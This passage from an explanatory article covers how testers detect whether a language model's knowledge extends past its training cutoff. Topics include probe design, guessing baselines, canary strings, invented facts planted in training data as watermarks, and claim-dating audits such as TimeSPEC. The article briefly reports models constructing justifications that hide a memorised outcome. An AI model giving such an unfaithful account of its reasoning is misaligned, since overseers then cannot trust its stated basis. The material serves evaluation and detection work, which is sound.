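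Some questions were about results older than the article they came from. For example, one question based on a report from April 2022 was about the winner of the 2021 Grand National, a horse race run a year earlier. The article's date doesn't show when the answer to such a question became known, because coverage of this year's race routinely mentions last year's winner.

Others asked about something already announced, such as the date of Queen Elizabeth II's funeral or of the London premiere of the second *Avatar* film. A few days' notice matters little if the event is months after *T*, but it can invalidate a probe close to the cutoff. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* gives an example with GPT-4o, whose stated cutoff is October 2023. The model at first answered that it had no information about any meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping in 2023. When the system prompt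 gave its cutoff as November 2023, it correctly answered that they had met on November 15. The researchers conclude that the model could have guessed the date without later training data. The official announcement came on November 8, but Reuters had reported in early October that the White House was planning a meeting, and the two men met at a summit already scheduled for that week.

Old facts that reach the news late are the hardest to date. In February 2022, many outlets reported that Volodymyr Zelensky had voiced Paddington Bear in the Ukrainian release of the film *Paddington*. The film was already years old, and Pęzik and colleagues rejected a question about this. They accepted a question about what Arthur Conan Doyle was doing according to the 1921 census, even though the event was a century old. The census returns were closed to the public until January 2022, when newspapers reported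 that he appeared to have been holding a séance. The date when a fact could first be known may therefore differ from both the date of the event and the date of the article. However, the Conan Doyle question has a weakness, because a séance is a fairly good guess for a famous spiritualist.

Human checkers also disagree about what counts as predictable. Daily Oracle's filter scores every question from 0 to 2 on seven criteria, including whether anyone could have answered it before publication, and keeps those with at least 13 of the 14 points. When four people applied the same criteria to 60 questions, their agreement was fair (Fleiss' kappa was 0.26, where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect). It therefore makes sense to have at least two people check each probe and drop those that any of them could have guessed.

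Even good probes become less useful as developers release models with later cutoffs. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) points out this problem for any fixed set of forecasting questions, so alongside its own questions it provides a method for generating new ones from monthly news archives.

### How wording changes the answer

Even a well-chosen fact can give a misleading result if it replaced an older one, because the model may have learned both and answer with the older one. Phan and Nguyen (2026) studied this in *ViAdminShift*, using a Vietnamese reform that changed thousands of facts at once. On July 1, 2025, Vietnam went from 63 provinces to 34, abolished all 696 districts, and replaced 10,035 communes and wards with 3,321 new ones. The National Assembly had adopted the new list of provinces on June 12, so the first-knowable date for that list is at least 19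 days before the reform took effect.

The benchmark has 7,995 questions, which a program generated from official tables using fixed templates. For nearly all the questions whose answer changed, the benchmark also stores the old answer, so that a scorer can distinguish outdated answers from other mistakes. Places that the reform did not change serve as controls. At the local level, the design crosses whether the province changed with whether the ward changed (Phan and Nguyen call every local unit a ward).

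To study the effect of wording, they put a smaller set of questions to 67 models. A typical question gave a ward's old address and asked which province the ward is in. Each question came in three versions: a plain one, one that began with "as of" and a recent month, and one that began "after the 2025 reorganization". Twenty models counted as knowing the reform, meaning that they gave only the new province for at least half of the affected wards when the question named the reform.

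Fourteen of those 20 models gave only the new province in 11% or fewer of their answers to the plain questions, and the other six did so in 24% to 55%. Eight models reached 100% when the question named the reform, and six did when it added only a date. Claude Haiku 5.5 rose from about 1% on the plain questions to 20% with a date and 78% with the reform named. A tester who used only plain questions would have wrongly concluded that the training data for most of these models ended before the reform. Many LLMLagBench questions avoid this problem because they name the event, such as those that ask when someone died.

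Naming the event can also help a model guess, because a model told that provinces have merged can pick a plausible neighbour. MiniMax-M3, which failed the test for knowledge of the reform, scored 0% on the plain questions but 43% when the question named the reform. When the question gave only a date, MiniMax-M3 and two other models that had shown the same pattern scored between 1% and 8%. Phan and Nguyen therefore treat the dated version as the better measure of what a model has learned but does not use by default.

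With either addition to the question, Kimi-K3 and GLM-5.3 also began to place wards that had not changed province in a neighbouring one, and their accuracy on these wards fell by 18 to 21 percentage points. Some of their correct answers about changed wards may therefore reflect a general tendency to name a different province.

The position of the date also mattered. Phan and Nguyen put the current date in the system prompt of 12 models with step-by-step reasoning turned off. Ten of them still gave only the old province in 68% to 100% of their answers. With reasoning on and an "as of" date in the question, seven of eight models never gave the old province alone. These comparisons used 80 addresses and single runs, and Phan and Nguyen had not planned them in advance.

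An old answer isn't always a mistake, since a question that names an abolished district could reasonably be about the old map. To check this, some models were also asked about wards by their new names. Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1 then gave the new province first in 85% to 93% of answers, so they had probably given the old province earlier because the question used an old address. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash still gave the old province for 82% of the new names that had also existed before the reform.

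Testers should also decide beforehand how to score answers that mention both the old and new provinces. On the plain questions about old addresses, Fable 5.1 gave the new province alone in only 2% of its answers but mentioned it in 86%, often as a note after the old one.

The reform also shows why a wrong answer is weak evidence of a model's cutoff. The four oldest of the 13 Claude models tested gave the new province at most 5% of the time under any wording. One of them was Claude Haiku 4.5, which Anthropic trained on data up to July 2025. The data could have included reports of the reform, but perhaps too few for the model to retain the details. Models are even less likely to retain local details. Four other models gave the new province for 68% to 84% of the affected wards, but gave the new ward name for at most 4% of renamed wards. Prominent facts are therefore better for showing that a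 model was not trained on data from a period, although they are also more likely to have leaked early.

### How much guessing can explain

Multiple-choice questions make scoring easy but reward guessing. Suppose a tester asks 40 questions with eight options each, the number of options in Shankar's quiz. A model that picks at random will get 40 × 1/8 = 5 right on average. The number of correct guesses follows a binomial distribution, which *Exploring the Expertise of Large Language Models in Materials Science* (2025) also uses to set a chance baseline for a multiple-choice exam. The probability of 12 or more correct answers is

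P(*X* ≥ 12) = Σ C(40, *k*) (1/8)^*k* (7/8)^(40−*k*), summed from *k* = 12 to 40,

where C(40, *k*) is the number of ways to choose which *k* questions the model gets right. The sum is 0.00274, or about 1 in 364. A score of 12 therefore looks like strong evidence that the model knew some of the answers.

This conclusion depends heavily on the rate of one in eight. If a model can rule out half of the options as implausible, it is really guessing among four, and 12 correct answers are unremarkable:

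| Chance of guessing each answer | Expected score out of 40 | Probability of 12 or more |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 8 | 5 | 0.3% |
| 1 in 5 | 8 | 8.8% |
| 1 in 4 | 10 | 28.5% |

The formula also assumes that the questions are independent. Five questions about the same election are not, because a model that guesses the winner may get all five right. High scores are then more likely than the formula implies.

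A model with recent background knowledge can usually predict events soon after its cutoff better than chance, because much of the near future resembles the recent past. Dai and colleagues tested models on Daily Oracle's four-option questions, where random choice would score 25%. GPT-3.5 averaged 43% on events from 2024, more than two years after its September 2021 cutoff. GPT-4, with a cutoff of April 2023, averaged 52%.

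Weak wrong options explain part of this. Dai and colleagues note that a language model wrote the wrong options, which may be less likely than the true outcome. For example, one of the four options for Apple's year-to-date share price gain at the end of June 2024 is 149.5%. *Corpus Prevalence of Multiple-Choice Question Options* (2026) cites earlier research in which models generally beat chance even when they saw only the options and not the question.

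*Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* reports an experiment showing that questions can contain strong cues to their own answers. The researchers trained DeBERTa, a small language model released in 2021, on some of the Daily Oracle questions and tested it on later ones. It had no news articles and no information about the outcomes, but it answered up to 80% of the four-option questions correctly. The researchers then generated new questions with a newer model and better instructions, and the classifier still scored 55%. A model that has not trained on such questions may pick up fewer of these cues, but the 25% expected from random guessing is clearly not a safe baseline.

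Yes-or-no questions drawn from news have a similar flaw, because newspapers mostly report things that happened. One question in the same benchmark is whether someone would find a body in a trash can on a particular block of a Detroit street in early November 2024. Nobody would think to ask this unless it had happened, so the detail gives away the answer.

A control model is a better way to find the guessing rate. The tester puts the same questions to a model whose training ended before any of the events. That model cannot have memorised the answers, so its score estimates what guessing and background knowledge can achieve. If it gets 10 of the 40 right, a score of 12 for the tested model is weak evidence. If it gets 5, a score of 12 is stronger evidence, but a single control on 40 questions gives only a rough estimate. With 5 correct answers, the 95% confidence interval for the guessing rate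 runs from about 4% to 27%. Hundreds of questions or several control models would narrow that range. Li and colleagues used four older models in this way, and the models' average score of close to 25% suggests that well-written options can keep guessing near its nominal rate.

The control also has to be good enough at guessing, or the tested model's greater skill could look like memorisation. GPT-3.5 would be a poor control for GPT-4, which scored about nine points higher on Daily Oracle's 2024 questions even though both models' stated cutoffs came before 2024. Testers can partly correct for this by adding questions about events that neither model could have seen. Suppose the tested model gets 18 of 40 questions about May right and the control gets 10. On 40 questions about October, after both cutoffs, they get 12 and 9. The tested model leads by 3 in October without memorisation, so memorisation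 might account for about 5 of its 8-question lead in May.

That correction assumes that the usual lead stays the same from month to month. It may not, according to Zhang and Stadie (2026) in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, because a model legitimately knows more about the months near its cutoff and so guesses better about events close to that date. In their analysis, the control's accuracy must change with the date of the questions in the same way as the tested model's, though its overall ability can differ. They compared Qwen3.5-35B-A3B with GPT-5, chosen for its similar pattern, and found no significant sign that memorised outcomes had improved Qwen's forecasts. When they used the much weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo as the control instead, the estimated benefit from memorisation rose to 0.055 on their scale of squared forecast error. The best control is therefore a model of similar ability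 whose training ended only shortly before the events.

### Facts created for the test

Testers can make a correct guess almost impossible by creating the fact themselves. A random string of 32 hexadecimal digits has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values. If a tester generates one today, no existing model can have memorised it, and none can work it out by reasoning. A model that outputs the string must have received it at the time of use, perhaps from the prompt or a retrieved page. To check whether search is off, a tester can put a new string on a web page and ask the model what the page contains.

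Unlike post-cutoff facts, canary strings are in the data before training. *A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models* (2024) defines a canary string as a unique sequence of characters that someone includes in a dataset or document to find out whether a model trained on it. BIG-bench, a large collection of test tasks, has one in every task. If a model can reproduce the string without seeing it in its input, the training data probably included the tasks or another text that quoted the string.

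*AgentFairBench* (2026), a test of discrimination by AI agents, has a canary in both its public files and its unpublished questions. Software first searches a model's output for an exact copy, ignoring differences in capital letters and spacing. It then looks for near-copies with the formula

similarity = 1 − (number of single-character edits) / (length of the longer string).

The second step detects a model that has memorised the string but outputs it with a character changed or missing. But 22 of the canary's 28 characters spell out the benchmark's name and the word "canary", with hyphens. A model could produce these by guesswork and score 22/28, or about 0.79, without having memorised any of the six random characters. A near-match is therefore convincing evidence of memorisation only if it includes most of the random part.

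Random strings are also easy to spot and delete. In *Robust Data Watermarking in Language Models by Injecting Fictitious Knowledge*, Cui, Wei and colleagues (2025) instead planted invented facts to help copyright holders detect use of their text. They had a language model make up a dish called Heritage Pie, then randomly chose its country of origin (Argentina) and three ingredients (pheasant, okra and papaya). Another model wrote many different short documents about the dish. Cui and colleagues added these to 100 million tokens of ordinary training text and trained models with 160 million parameters from scratch.

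To test recall, they measured the model's loss, a surprise score, on the planted fact. They compared it with the loss on 1,000 control statements that had other attributes, such as a Heritage Pie from France. The result is a z-score:

*z* = (loss on the planted fact − average loss on the controls) / standard deviation of the controls.

A negative score means that the model assigns a higher probability to the planted version than to the alternatives. Scores below about −1.7 are statistically significant at the 5% level. Like a control model in a quiz, the controls provide a baseline, which here is how probable the model rates a pie from any other country.

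With 256 or more documents, the score was significant for every document length tested. That many documents made up less than 0.1% of the training text. Facts with more attributes were easier to detect, and increasing the training text to a billion tokens weakened the signal. Varied wording also weakened it slightly, but made the documents harder to filter out. Cui and colleagues built a filter that looks for phrases with unusual frequency or loss. It could pick out random strings, repeated passages and lightly altered copies, but it did not separate the Heritage Pie documents from ordinary text.

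Cui and colleagues also tested two larger models, OLMo-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, which had already trained on trillions of tokens. They trained each model on another 100 million tokens, which included 1,000 Heritage Pie documents, and then on trivia questions. When asked about the pie's attributes, OLMo gave the planted answer 76.5% of the time and Llama 69.3%, far above chance. This version of the test requires only the model's answers, so outsiders can use it on commercial models.

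The planted documents were unusually concentrated, however, and came near the end of training for the larger models. A few web pages among trillions of tokens would affect a model much less, so if it fails to recall a planted fact, that does not show that the developer left the page out. But if the fact went online on a known date and appeared nowhere else, a model that recalls it without retrieval has training data from that date or later. This works only while the fact stays in the planted documents. Heritage Pie has been in a published paper since 2025, so a newer model that links it to Argentina may have trained on the paper.

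## Dating the claims in a text

With a temporal probe, the tester starts from a dated fact and checks whether the model knows it. Often, though, the tester has only a finished text, such as a forecast or a report, and can't choose which facts are in it. The tester then has to pick out the datable claims, find out when anyone could first have known each one, and compare those dates with the cutoff.

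Zhang and colleagues give the most detailed method for dating claims. Their method audits forecasts about past events, so it compares each claim with *R*, the date at which the forecaster's information was supposed to end. Someone testing for novelty can follow the same steps but should compare each claim with *T*, the end of the training data, and leave the usual margin of a few months.

### Splitting sentences into claims

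A single sentence can contain claims with different dates. *CREDENCE* (2026), which describes a system for splitting sentences, gives the example of a sentence saying that Albert Einstein published special relativity in 1905 and received a Nobel Prize in 1921. A model trained on text up to 1910 could have memorised the first claim but not the second.

Each claim also has to make sense on its own, or nobody can look it up. When the system first splits the Einstein sentence, the second claim begins with "He". A check flags the pronoun, and a repair step replaces it with Einstein's name.

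Some claims relate two facts. The splitting instructions in *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) tell the model to look for these claims first, including causes, comparisons and attributions. Attributions are particularly easy to misdate. If a text says that a minister admitted in June that a bridge had failed its inspection in March, the admission and the inspection result need separate dates. The admission was first knowable in June, but the result may have been public since March.

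Zhang and colleagues made the forecasting models' output easier to split into claims by requiring the models to list their evidence as numbered facts, each with a source date, before reasoning from it. Ordinary prose has no such list, and they leave open-ended text to future work.

### Nine categories of claim

Many claims can be dated without a search. Zhang and colleagues sort claims into nine categories, which fall into three tiers according to whether the category alone is enough to date the claim.

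| Tier | Category | Example | First-knowable date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Timeless definition | The formula for a forecasting score | Minus infinity |
| Safe | Stable attribute | The US Supreme Court has nine justices | Before *R*, if the attribute was stable up to then |
| Needs a date | State at a given time | US oil demand was falling in late 2019 | Earliest source that confirms it |
| Needs a date | Measurement | Apple's revenue for its 2019 financial year | Day the figure came out |
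| Needs a date | Comparison | Boeing had a higher debt ratio than Airbus in 2019 | Later of the dates for the two figures |
| Needs a date | Event | Microsoft won a cloud contract on October 25, 2019 | Day of the event or its announcement |
| Needs a date | Publication | A Reuters article gave Ford's market share | Day of publication |
| Leaked | Outcome to be forecast | A player's new contract, when the question is his salary | After *R* by definition |
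| Leaked | Consequence of that outcome | The contract took the team over a tax threshold | After *R* by definition |

If a claim fits more than one category, a fixed order of precedence determines which one applies, with the two leaked categories first and the two safe ones last. The safe and leaked tiers together accounted for 30% to 50% of the claims in the experiments, which avoided many searches. The leaked tier exists only because a forecast has a known question, so in any other text every claim that depends on time needs a date.

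One forecast shows how the sorting can go wrong. The question was whether Elon Musk would face sanctions for a tweet about taking Tesla private, and *R* was September 1, 2018. Qwen3.5-35B, one of the models tested, made seven claims in its answer. Three described events in August, including the tweet. Three concerned Musk's settlement with the US financial regulator, which the model dated to late August although it came on September 29. The last gave the size of the fine, which revealed the outcome.

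The method correctly found that the last four claims had leaked, but it classified the three August events as timeless definitions. These events are clearly dated, and claims classified as timeless never get a date check. The mistake did no harm here because all three events happened before September. However, Zhang and colleagues cite this example as saving 57% of the searches (four claims out of seven). If the August events had been classified correctly, the saving would have been one out of seven.

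### Finding the earliest source

For claims in the middle tier, Zhang and colleagues start from the source date supplied by the forecasting model. A small language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, judges whether that date is plausible. If the date is implausible or missing, software retrieves up to three web results, and a model picks the earliest reliable date of public availability from them.

Three search results may be too few to find the earliest source for a claim. *KoAGE* (Kim, Jeon and Lee, 2026) dates 4,271 new Korean words by their earliest use in the right sense. In a sample of 200 words, the earliest use found in the top 1,000 search results was among the first ten for only 53% of the words, and among the first 200 for 85%. News events are probably easier to date, since coverage tends to start on the day, but there too a missed source can only make a claim look newer than it is.

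A shallow search makes too many references look post-cutoff. It makes sense to search most thoroughly when a claim seems to date from just after the cutoff, and to look specifically for texts from before the cutoff. One reliable earlier text is enough to rule the claim out as post-cutoff.

*ExAnte* uses two versions of a Wikipedia page, rather than an open search, to date claims about the page's topic. One version is archived from close to *R*, and the other is the latest. A model checks each claim against both, and a claim that only the latest version supports counts as leaked. This is quick and repeatable, but an encyclopedia page leaves out most of what was known about its subject. If an editor added a 2012 fact in 2020, the method would treat it as new. For claims about scientific papers, *ExAnte* instead queries several academic databases and uses the earliest date.

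The wording of a claim can also change its date. *Teaching Large Language Models When Not to Know* (Ding, Wu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes scheduled events from completed ones. Before an election, a text may properly say that the vote will take place in November, but not that it took place or who won. A tester who records both kinds of claim as "election, November" would lose this distinction.

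The rules for vague dates apply to quarters as well as years. "The third quarter of 2023" becomes September 30 in a leakage audit and July 1 in a novelty test.

### Weighting claims by their influence

After dating the claims, the simplest summary is the share that came too late, which is what ExAnte reports for each text. But a forecast may mention a leaked fact in passing or depend on it entirely. Zhang and colleagues therefore weight each claim by its Shapley value, a measure from game theory of how much each contributor adds to a joint result. Here it is the claim's average contribution to the forecast across all possible orders of adding the claims:

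φᵢ = Σ [ |*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*! ] × [ *v*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*S*) ].

The sum runs over every set *S* of claims that leaves out claim *i*, and *n* is the total number of claims. The value *v*(*S*) is how far the forecast moves from its baseline when the model's input contains only the claims in *S*. The factorial fraction is the proportion of orderings of the *n* claims in which exactly the claims in *S* come before claim *i*.

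A made-up forecast with two claims, A and B, shows the calculation. Suppose A alone moves the forecast by 0.30, B alone by 0.20, and both together by 0.40, because they partly repeat each other. If A comes first, it contributes 0.30 and B adds 0.10. If B comes first, it contributes 0.20 and A adds 0.20. The averages are 0.25 for A and 0.15 for B, which add up to the full 0.40.

The leaked share is then

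leaked share = Σ |φᵢ| ℓᵢ / Σ |φᵢ|,

where ℓᵢ is 1 if claim *i* leaked and 0 if it did not. The absolute values are there because a claim can push a forecast down as well as up. For example, take four claims with weights 0.30, 0.10, 0.05 and 0.05, and suppose that the first and third leaked. The leaked share is (0.30 + 0.05) / 0.50, or 70%. By count, it would be two out of four, or 50%. If the model padded its answer with six harmless claims that had no effect on the forecast, the count would fall to 20% and the weighted share would stay at 70%.

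An exact calculation requires one forecast for every subset of the claims, or 256 for eight claims and more than a million for twenty. For texts with more than eight claims, Zhang and colleagues estimate the weights from a sample of at most 1,200 subsets.

Weighting claims by their influence matters because leaks can be concentrated in the most influential ones. In one test, Qwen3.5-35B predicted the salaries of 137 basketball players, with only an instruction to respect the date limit. The most influential claim had leaked in 70.8% of the forecasts, while the average leak rate among the five most influential claims was 48.2%. A novelty test rarely needs weights, because one correct post-cutoff claim is enough to show that some of the text's information is novel.

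### What the experiment isolated

The main experiment tested Qwen3.5-35B, Kimi-K2.5 and Claude Sonnet 4 on 1,942 questions that resolved before all three models' cutoffs and 827 that resolved after. The earlier questions came from Autocast, a collection drawn from public forecasting tournaments, and the later ones from ForecastBench, which keeps adding new questions.

Each model answered under four set-ups. The simplest was a prompt to use only information from before *R*. The second added a review, in which a model without search tools checked the claims and had the forecast redone if any seemed to date from *R* or later. The third had a date-filtered web search but no review. The fourth, which Zhang and colleagues call TimeSPEC, combined search and review. The table gives the leaked share of the reasoning for Qwen, Kimi and Claude, in that order.

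| Set-up | Questions resolved before the cutoffs | Questions resolved after the cutoffs |
|---|---|---|
| Date instruction only | 5.2%, 2.7%, 1.0% | 0.6%, 0.5%, 0.2% |
| With review | 1.6%, 1.7%, 0.8% | 0.5%, 0.4%, 0.2% |
| With date-filtered search | 13.1%, 8.9%, 4.7% | 16.7%, 17.0%, 18.5% |
| TimeSPEC | 1.8%, 1.0%, 0.8% | 3.7%, 2.7%, 4.2% |

Without search, the share on the later questions has a floor of 0.2% to 0.6%, which comes from invented claims with late dates. The higher share on the earlier questions suggests recall from memory, but the two sets come from different sources, and some of the gap could reflect differences in the kinds of questions.

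The effect of search is clearer, because only the search changes while the later questions stay the same. Search raised the leaked share from under 1% to between 16.7% and 18.5%, so almost all of the leakage with search must have come from retrieved pages. *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (2026) reports that such pages can pass a date filter when, for instance, someone has updated them since publication.

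With search, the leaked share was higher on the later questions than on the earlier ones. Both sources of leakage should have produced the opposite pattern, because memory could contribute only to the earlier questions and older pages have had more time to pick up later material. This is another reason to suspect that the two sets of questions differ in more than their dates.

### TimeSPEC

TimeSPEC makes the audit part of forecasting. It first runs date-filtered searches and drafts a forecast with a list of evidence. A supervisor model then dates every claim, running more searches to settle doubtful dates. If any claim dates from after the cutoff, the system searches again, writes a second draft and audits it. Finally, it produces a forecast from only the question and the approved claims.

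On the earlier questions, this cut the leaked share by 83% to 89% compared with search alone. Accuracy fell by only 0.3 to 1.5 points on a scale where a perfect forecaster scores 100.

Accuracy fell further when the models had little legitimate evidence to use. In one test, Qwen had to rank stocks by their returns from December 2019 to June 2020, using only information from before the covid pandemic. With just the date instruction it scored 0.704, where 0.5 means no correlation with the true ranking and 1 means a perfect match. With TimeSPEC it scored 0.613, and the leaked share fell from 26.0% to 12.2%. Much of the model's apparent skill probably came from leaked information about the pandemic. In predictions of US Supreme Court decisions, where earlier cases and legal texts provide plenty of evidence, TimeSPEC roughly halved the leaked share with no loss of accuracy.

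The low leaked shares need some caution because TimeSPEC's supervisor and the final evaluation use the same nine categories and the same instructions for checking dates. If the supervisor misses a kind of leak, the evaluation is likely to miss it too. If the model that writes the final forecast learned the outcome in training, that knowledge also remains in its parameters. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their system blocks such knowledge but does not remove it.

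### Invented events and wrong dates

The invented claims behind the floor get through because the auditing model is told to check when a claim became public, not whether it is true. An invented event with a late date therefore looks the same as a leak. This adds a fraction of a percentage point in an audit of forecasts, but it could ruin the result of a novelty test, because a false claim about the future is no evidence that later information reached the model.

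The remedy is to check that a claim is true before dating it. ExAnte does this for scientific papers, using a web search to discard titles that don't exist. Ding and colleagues sort general claims into three groups. A claim is acceptable if a reference text from before *R* supports it, leaked if only a later text does, and inaccurate rather than leaked if neither does.

Researchers dated the claims in Wikipedia-style factual text that models wrote under a date limit. For GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, between 13% and 17% of the claims leaked information from after the limit, and about 80% had support from before it. The remaining claims, roughly 2% to 5%, had no support at all, and an audit of dates alone could easily have misread them.

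True claims with wrong dates are harder to catch. One question in the salary test concerned Kevin Durant, who agreed to join the Brooklyn Nets on June 30, 2019, a week after *R* (June 23). Qwen's evidence included the terms of the contract, attributed to reports from "late June 2019". The reviewing model had no search tool and accepted the claim because "late June" could have meant a date before *R*. In the full evaluation, the date check dated the claim to June 30 and the claim carried 22% of the weight.

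A wrong date doesn't always stop the method from finding a leak. For a US appeals court case with *R* at the end of December 2017, Qwen correctly reported the outcome but dated it to January 11, 2018. The court ruled on February 27. Both dates fall after *R*, so the method still found the leak. If *R* had been at the end of January, the method would have missed the leak by relying on Qwen's date. A model's dates are therefore only a starting point for a search.

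### References that the text never states

A text can also contain later information that no sentence asserts. Ding and colleagues give the example of asking a model to describe Twitter as of May 2015, when Dick Costolo ran the company. If the model writes that Costolo was in charge of X, the claim about his job was knowable in 2015, but nobody could have known the company's new name until years later. A tester who dates only the claim about his job would miss the later name.

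Titles work the same way. A text that says "King Charles" attended a charity event in 2010 presupposes that he later took the throne. Before splitting the text, the tester should therefore list its names, titles and unusual terms and treat each as a separate claim, such as "this company is called X". That claim dates from when the name came into use or when someone first announced it.

New words are less reliable for dating a text than new names. Kim and colleagues treat the earliest use they find of a word as only an upper bound on when it was coined, because people may have used it earlier in places their search did not reach. They left out new meanings of existing words because it is hard to tell when a meaning became established. "Tweet", for example, was in use long before it meant a post on a website.

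A model may also understand or produce a new word without having seen it. When given only the word, the 13 commercial models in the Korean study correctly defined an average of 11% of words first attested after their cutoffs. Some new expressions can mostly be understood from their parts, such as the Korean term for economically inactive young people, which combines ordinary words for "rested" and "youth".

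The researchers also gave models the building blocks of words that the models had failed to define, and asked them to coin a word. In 63% of cases, GPT-5.6 Sol coined exactly the word that Korean speakers use. The building blocks made this much easier than coining a word from nothing, but the result shows that a model can arrive at a regularly formed word independently. An arbitrary new name, like X for Twitter, is much better evidence that a text contains later information.

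Some texts depend on later knowledge but contain no trace of it, so every claim in them could pass a date check. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (2026) describes models that were told to ignore later events when answering a question about Russia and Ukraine whose outcome came before their cutoffs. The models were always right and highly confident, but they justified their answers with historical base rates. The researchers suspect that the models had memorised the outcome and constructed the reasoning to fit it.

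Shapley weights do not help with this problem. A model that has memorised the outcome may give the same forecast whichever claims it is given, in which case all the weights will be close to zero. A low leaked share therefore shows that the stated reasons are free of leaked information, but the forecast itself may still depend on it.

### When a model is the judge

Dating thousands of claims by hand is impractical, so nearly all of these methods use language models as judges. Those judges have cutoffs too, and may wrongly label recent facts as invented. *HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) measured this by having models tell real bibliographic references from fabricated ones without looking them up. The real papers in the main set were nearly all from 2021 to 2023, and GPT-5.1 wrongly rejected 41.1% of them. It rejected 75.9% of real papers from 2024 and 2025.

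A judge like this would do worst on the claims that matter most in a novelty test, because it would reject true post-cutoff references as fabrications and keep the older material. Newer judges may do better, since Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7 wrongly rejected only 12.0% and 7.3% of the recent papers. The researchers could not establish whether these models were better at judging unfamiliar papers or had been trained on more of the recent ones.

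Search tools don't always solve the problem. When GPT-5.1 could query several databases, its rate of wrong rejections on the main set rose from 41.1% to 47.8%. It tended to reject a paper as soon as one database returned no match, although each database covers only part of the literature and may be slow to add recent work.

Even a fairly accurate judge will produce mostly false alarms if what it looks for is rare. HALLMARK calculates that, if 2% of references were fabricated, only about 16% of the flags from the best independent checker would be correct. Post-cutoff claims may be just as rare in an ordinary text, so a person should check each one that the judge reports. HALLMARK also recommends treating a paper as fabricated only when several sources agree that it is missing, and passing unclear cases to a human reviewer. A tester dating claims can do the same, and count any claim that remains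 unclear as undated.

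## Finding where a post-cutoff reference came from

A true claim that looks too recent for a model's training data may have come from a search result, from a line the provider (the company running the model) added to the input, or from training that went on longer than the tester thought. The claim's date is the same in every case, so the tester needs other evidence to identify the source.

### Nine possible sources

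| Source | Typical sign | Follow-up test |
|---|---|---|
| The user's input | The question, an attached file or an earlier chat contains the fact or a strong hint | Ask again in a new conversation without that material |
| Text inserted by the provider | With search off, the model knows today's date or recent news about the provider's own products | Ask by another route, such as the API instead of the app |
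| Retrieval or another tool | The log shows a search, or the wording matches a web page | Turn tools off, then give the model the saved pages one at a time |
| Later training, including updates that nobody announced | With tools off, the model knows many unrelated facts from the same weeks | Ask about more facts from those weeks, and repeat on an older version |
| A different model behind the same name | Answers differ between the app and the API, or change partway through a conversation | Repeat on a version with a fixed, dated name |
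| Human editing | The published text differs from the model's response | Compare it with the original response |
| Inference from earlier trends | The claim continues a known trend or follows a published schedule | Put the question to a model with an earlier cutoff |
| Lucky guess | There were few plausible answers, and the model's answer changes between runs | Repeat the question many times, and ask for details that nobody could guess |
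| Invention | No independent source supports the claim | Look for confirmation elsewhere |

The user's input can include more than the current conversation. Anthropic's app has optional settings that let Claude search past chats and build a memory from them, so an article someone pasted in last month could affect today's answer.

A tester who receives a text second-hand can easily overlook human editing. An editor may have replaced a former minister's name with that of a successor appointed after the cutoff, and no test of the model will reveal the edit.

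### Text that the provider inserts

The simplest post-cutoff reference is today's date. Willison (2025), in *GPT-5 has a hidden system prompt*, asked GPT-5 for the current date through OpenAI's API and got the right answer. He then added a system prompt telling the model to speak French, and got the same date in French. He concluded that OpenAI was adding the date in a hidden prompt that his own did not replace. A complaint on OpenAI's developer forum, *TO OPENAI*, quotes the inserted text, which gives the date and a knowledge cutoff of October 2024.

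A model that is given the current date can infer further post-cutoff claims from what it already knows, without any later training. For example, it can work out someone's current age or say correctly that a scheduled election has already taken place.

Developers can't always override the date supplied in a prompt. In February 2026, a developer who needed a test "frozen in time" told four models to treat February 6 as the current date. According to the developer's forum post, *OpenAI injecting a date into the prompt breaks evaluations*, GPT-5.2 and two Gemini models did so, but GPT-5 mini gave the real date, February 12, with the explanation that the system message took priority over the developer's instruction.

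Providers may also insert a cutoff date, and it can be wrong. In a 2024 forum thread, *Unwanted injection into new GPT-4o model system messages by OpenAI*, someone replying on the company's behalf confirmed that it adds a sentence about the cutoff for GPT-4o mini, and explained that the model makes more mistakes about the past year without it. Users in a later thread, *gpt-5.4 system prompt contains invalid cutoff of 2024-06*, reported GPT-5.4 outputs that gave June 2024 as the model's cutoff and cited its system prompt. One of these users could get news from as late as June 2025 without web search. A tester who relied on the inserted date could therefore mistake a year of memorised news for post-cutoff references.

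Some system prompts also contain news. Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4.6 system prompts* (2026) include the result of the 2024 US presidential election and the inauguration date, January 20, 2025. The same prompt puts the model's reliable knowledge cutoff at the end of May 2025, so the model could have learned these facts from the prompt, from training or from both. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* reports that an earlier Claude prompt contained the same sentence about the inauguration when the model's cutoff was November 2024. For that model, the inauguration date was a post-cutoff reference, and the prompt was the obvious source.

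Published prompts are useful evidence, but they don't give the full input. Anthropic publishes one version of each current prompt, which it uses in some chats with web search off, and its prompt updates don't apply to the API. Opus 5's prompt includes a notice about the suspension of Claude Fable 5, so comparing the app with the API can help show where Opus 5 got this information. If Opus 5 can describe the suspension in the app but not through the API with search off, the information probably comes from the notice. If it can describe the suspension in both, some of its training data probably dates from after June 12.

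Prompts also change, so the tester needs the version in use on the day of the query. Willison (2026) quoted the suspension notice on August 9, so an early dated copy exists.

### A new model under an old name

A product's weights can change while its name stays the same. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, an update on January 29, 2025 moved the training cutoff of GPT-4o in ChatGPT from November 2023 to June 2024. A correct answer about an event in March 2024 would therefore have been a post-cutoff reference in December 2024, but could have been memorised by February 2025.

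OpenAI announced that change but gave little detail about other updates. In its notes for one in August 2024, it said only that users tended to prefer the new version and that the team keeps improving the model by "adding good data, removing bad data". It didn't give the dates of the added data, so an outsider could detect newer material only by testing for it.

OpenAI's *Changelog* describes the API name "chat-latest" as pointing to the latest model available to paying ChatGPT users, and records new versions on August 6, October 7 and November 24, 2026. A tester who ran the same questions under this name in September and December would have tested different models.

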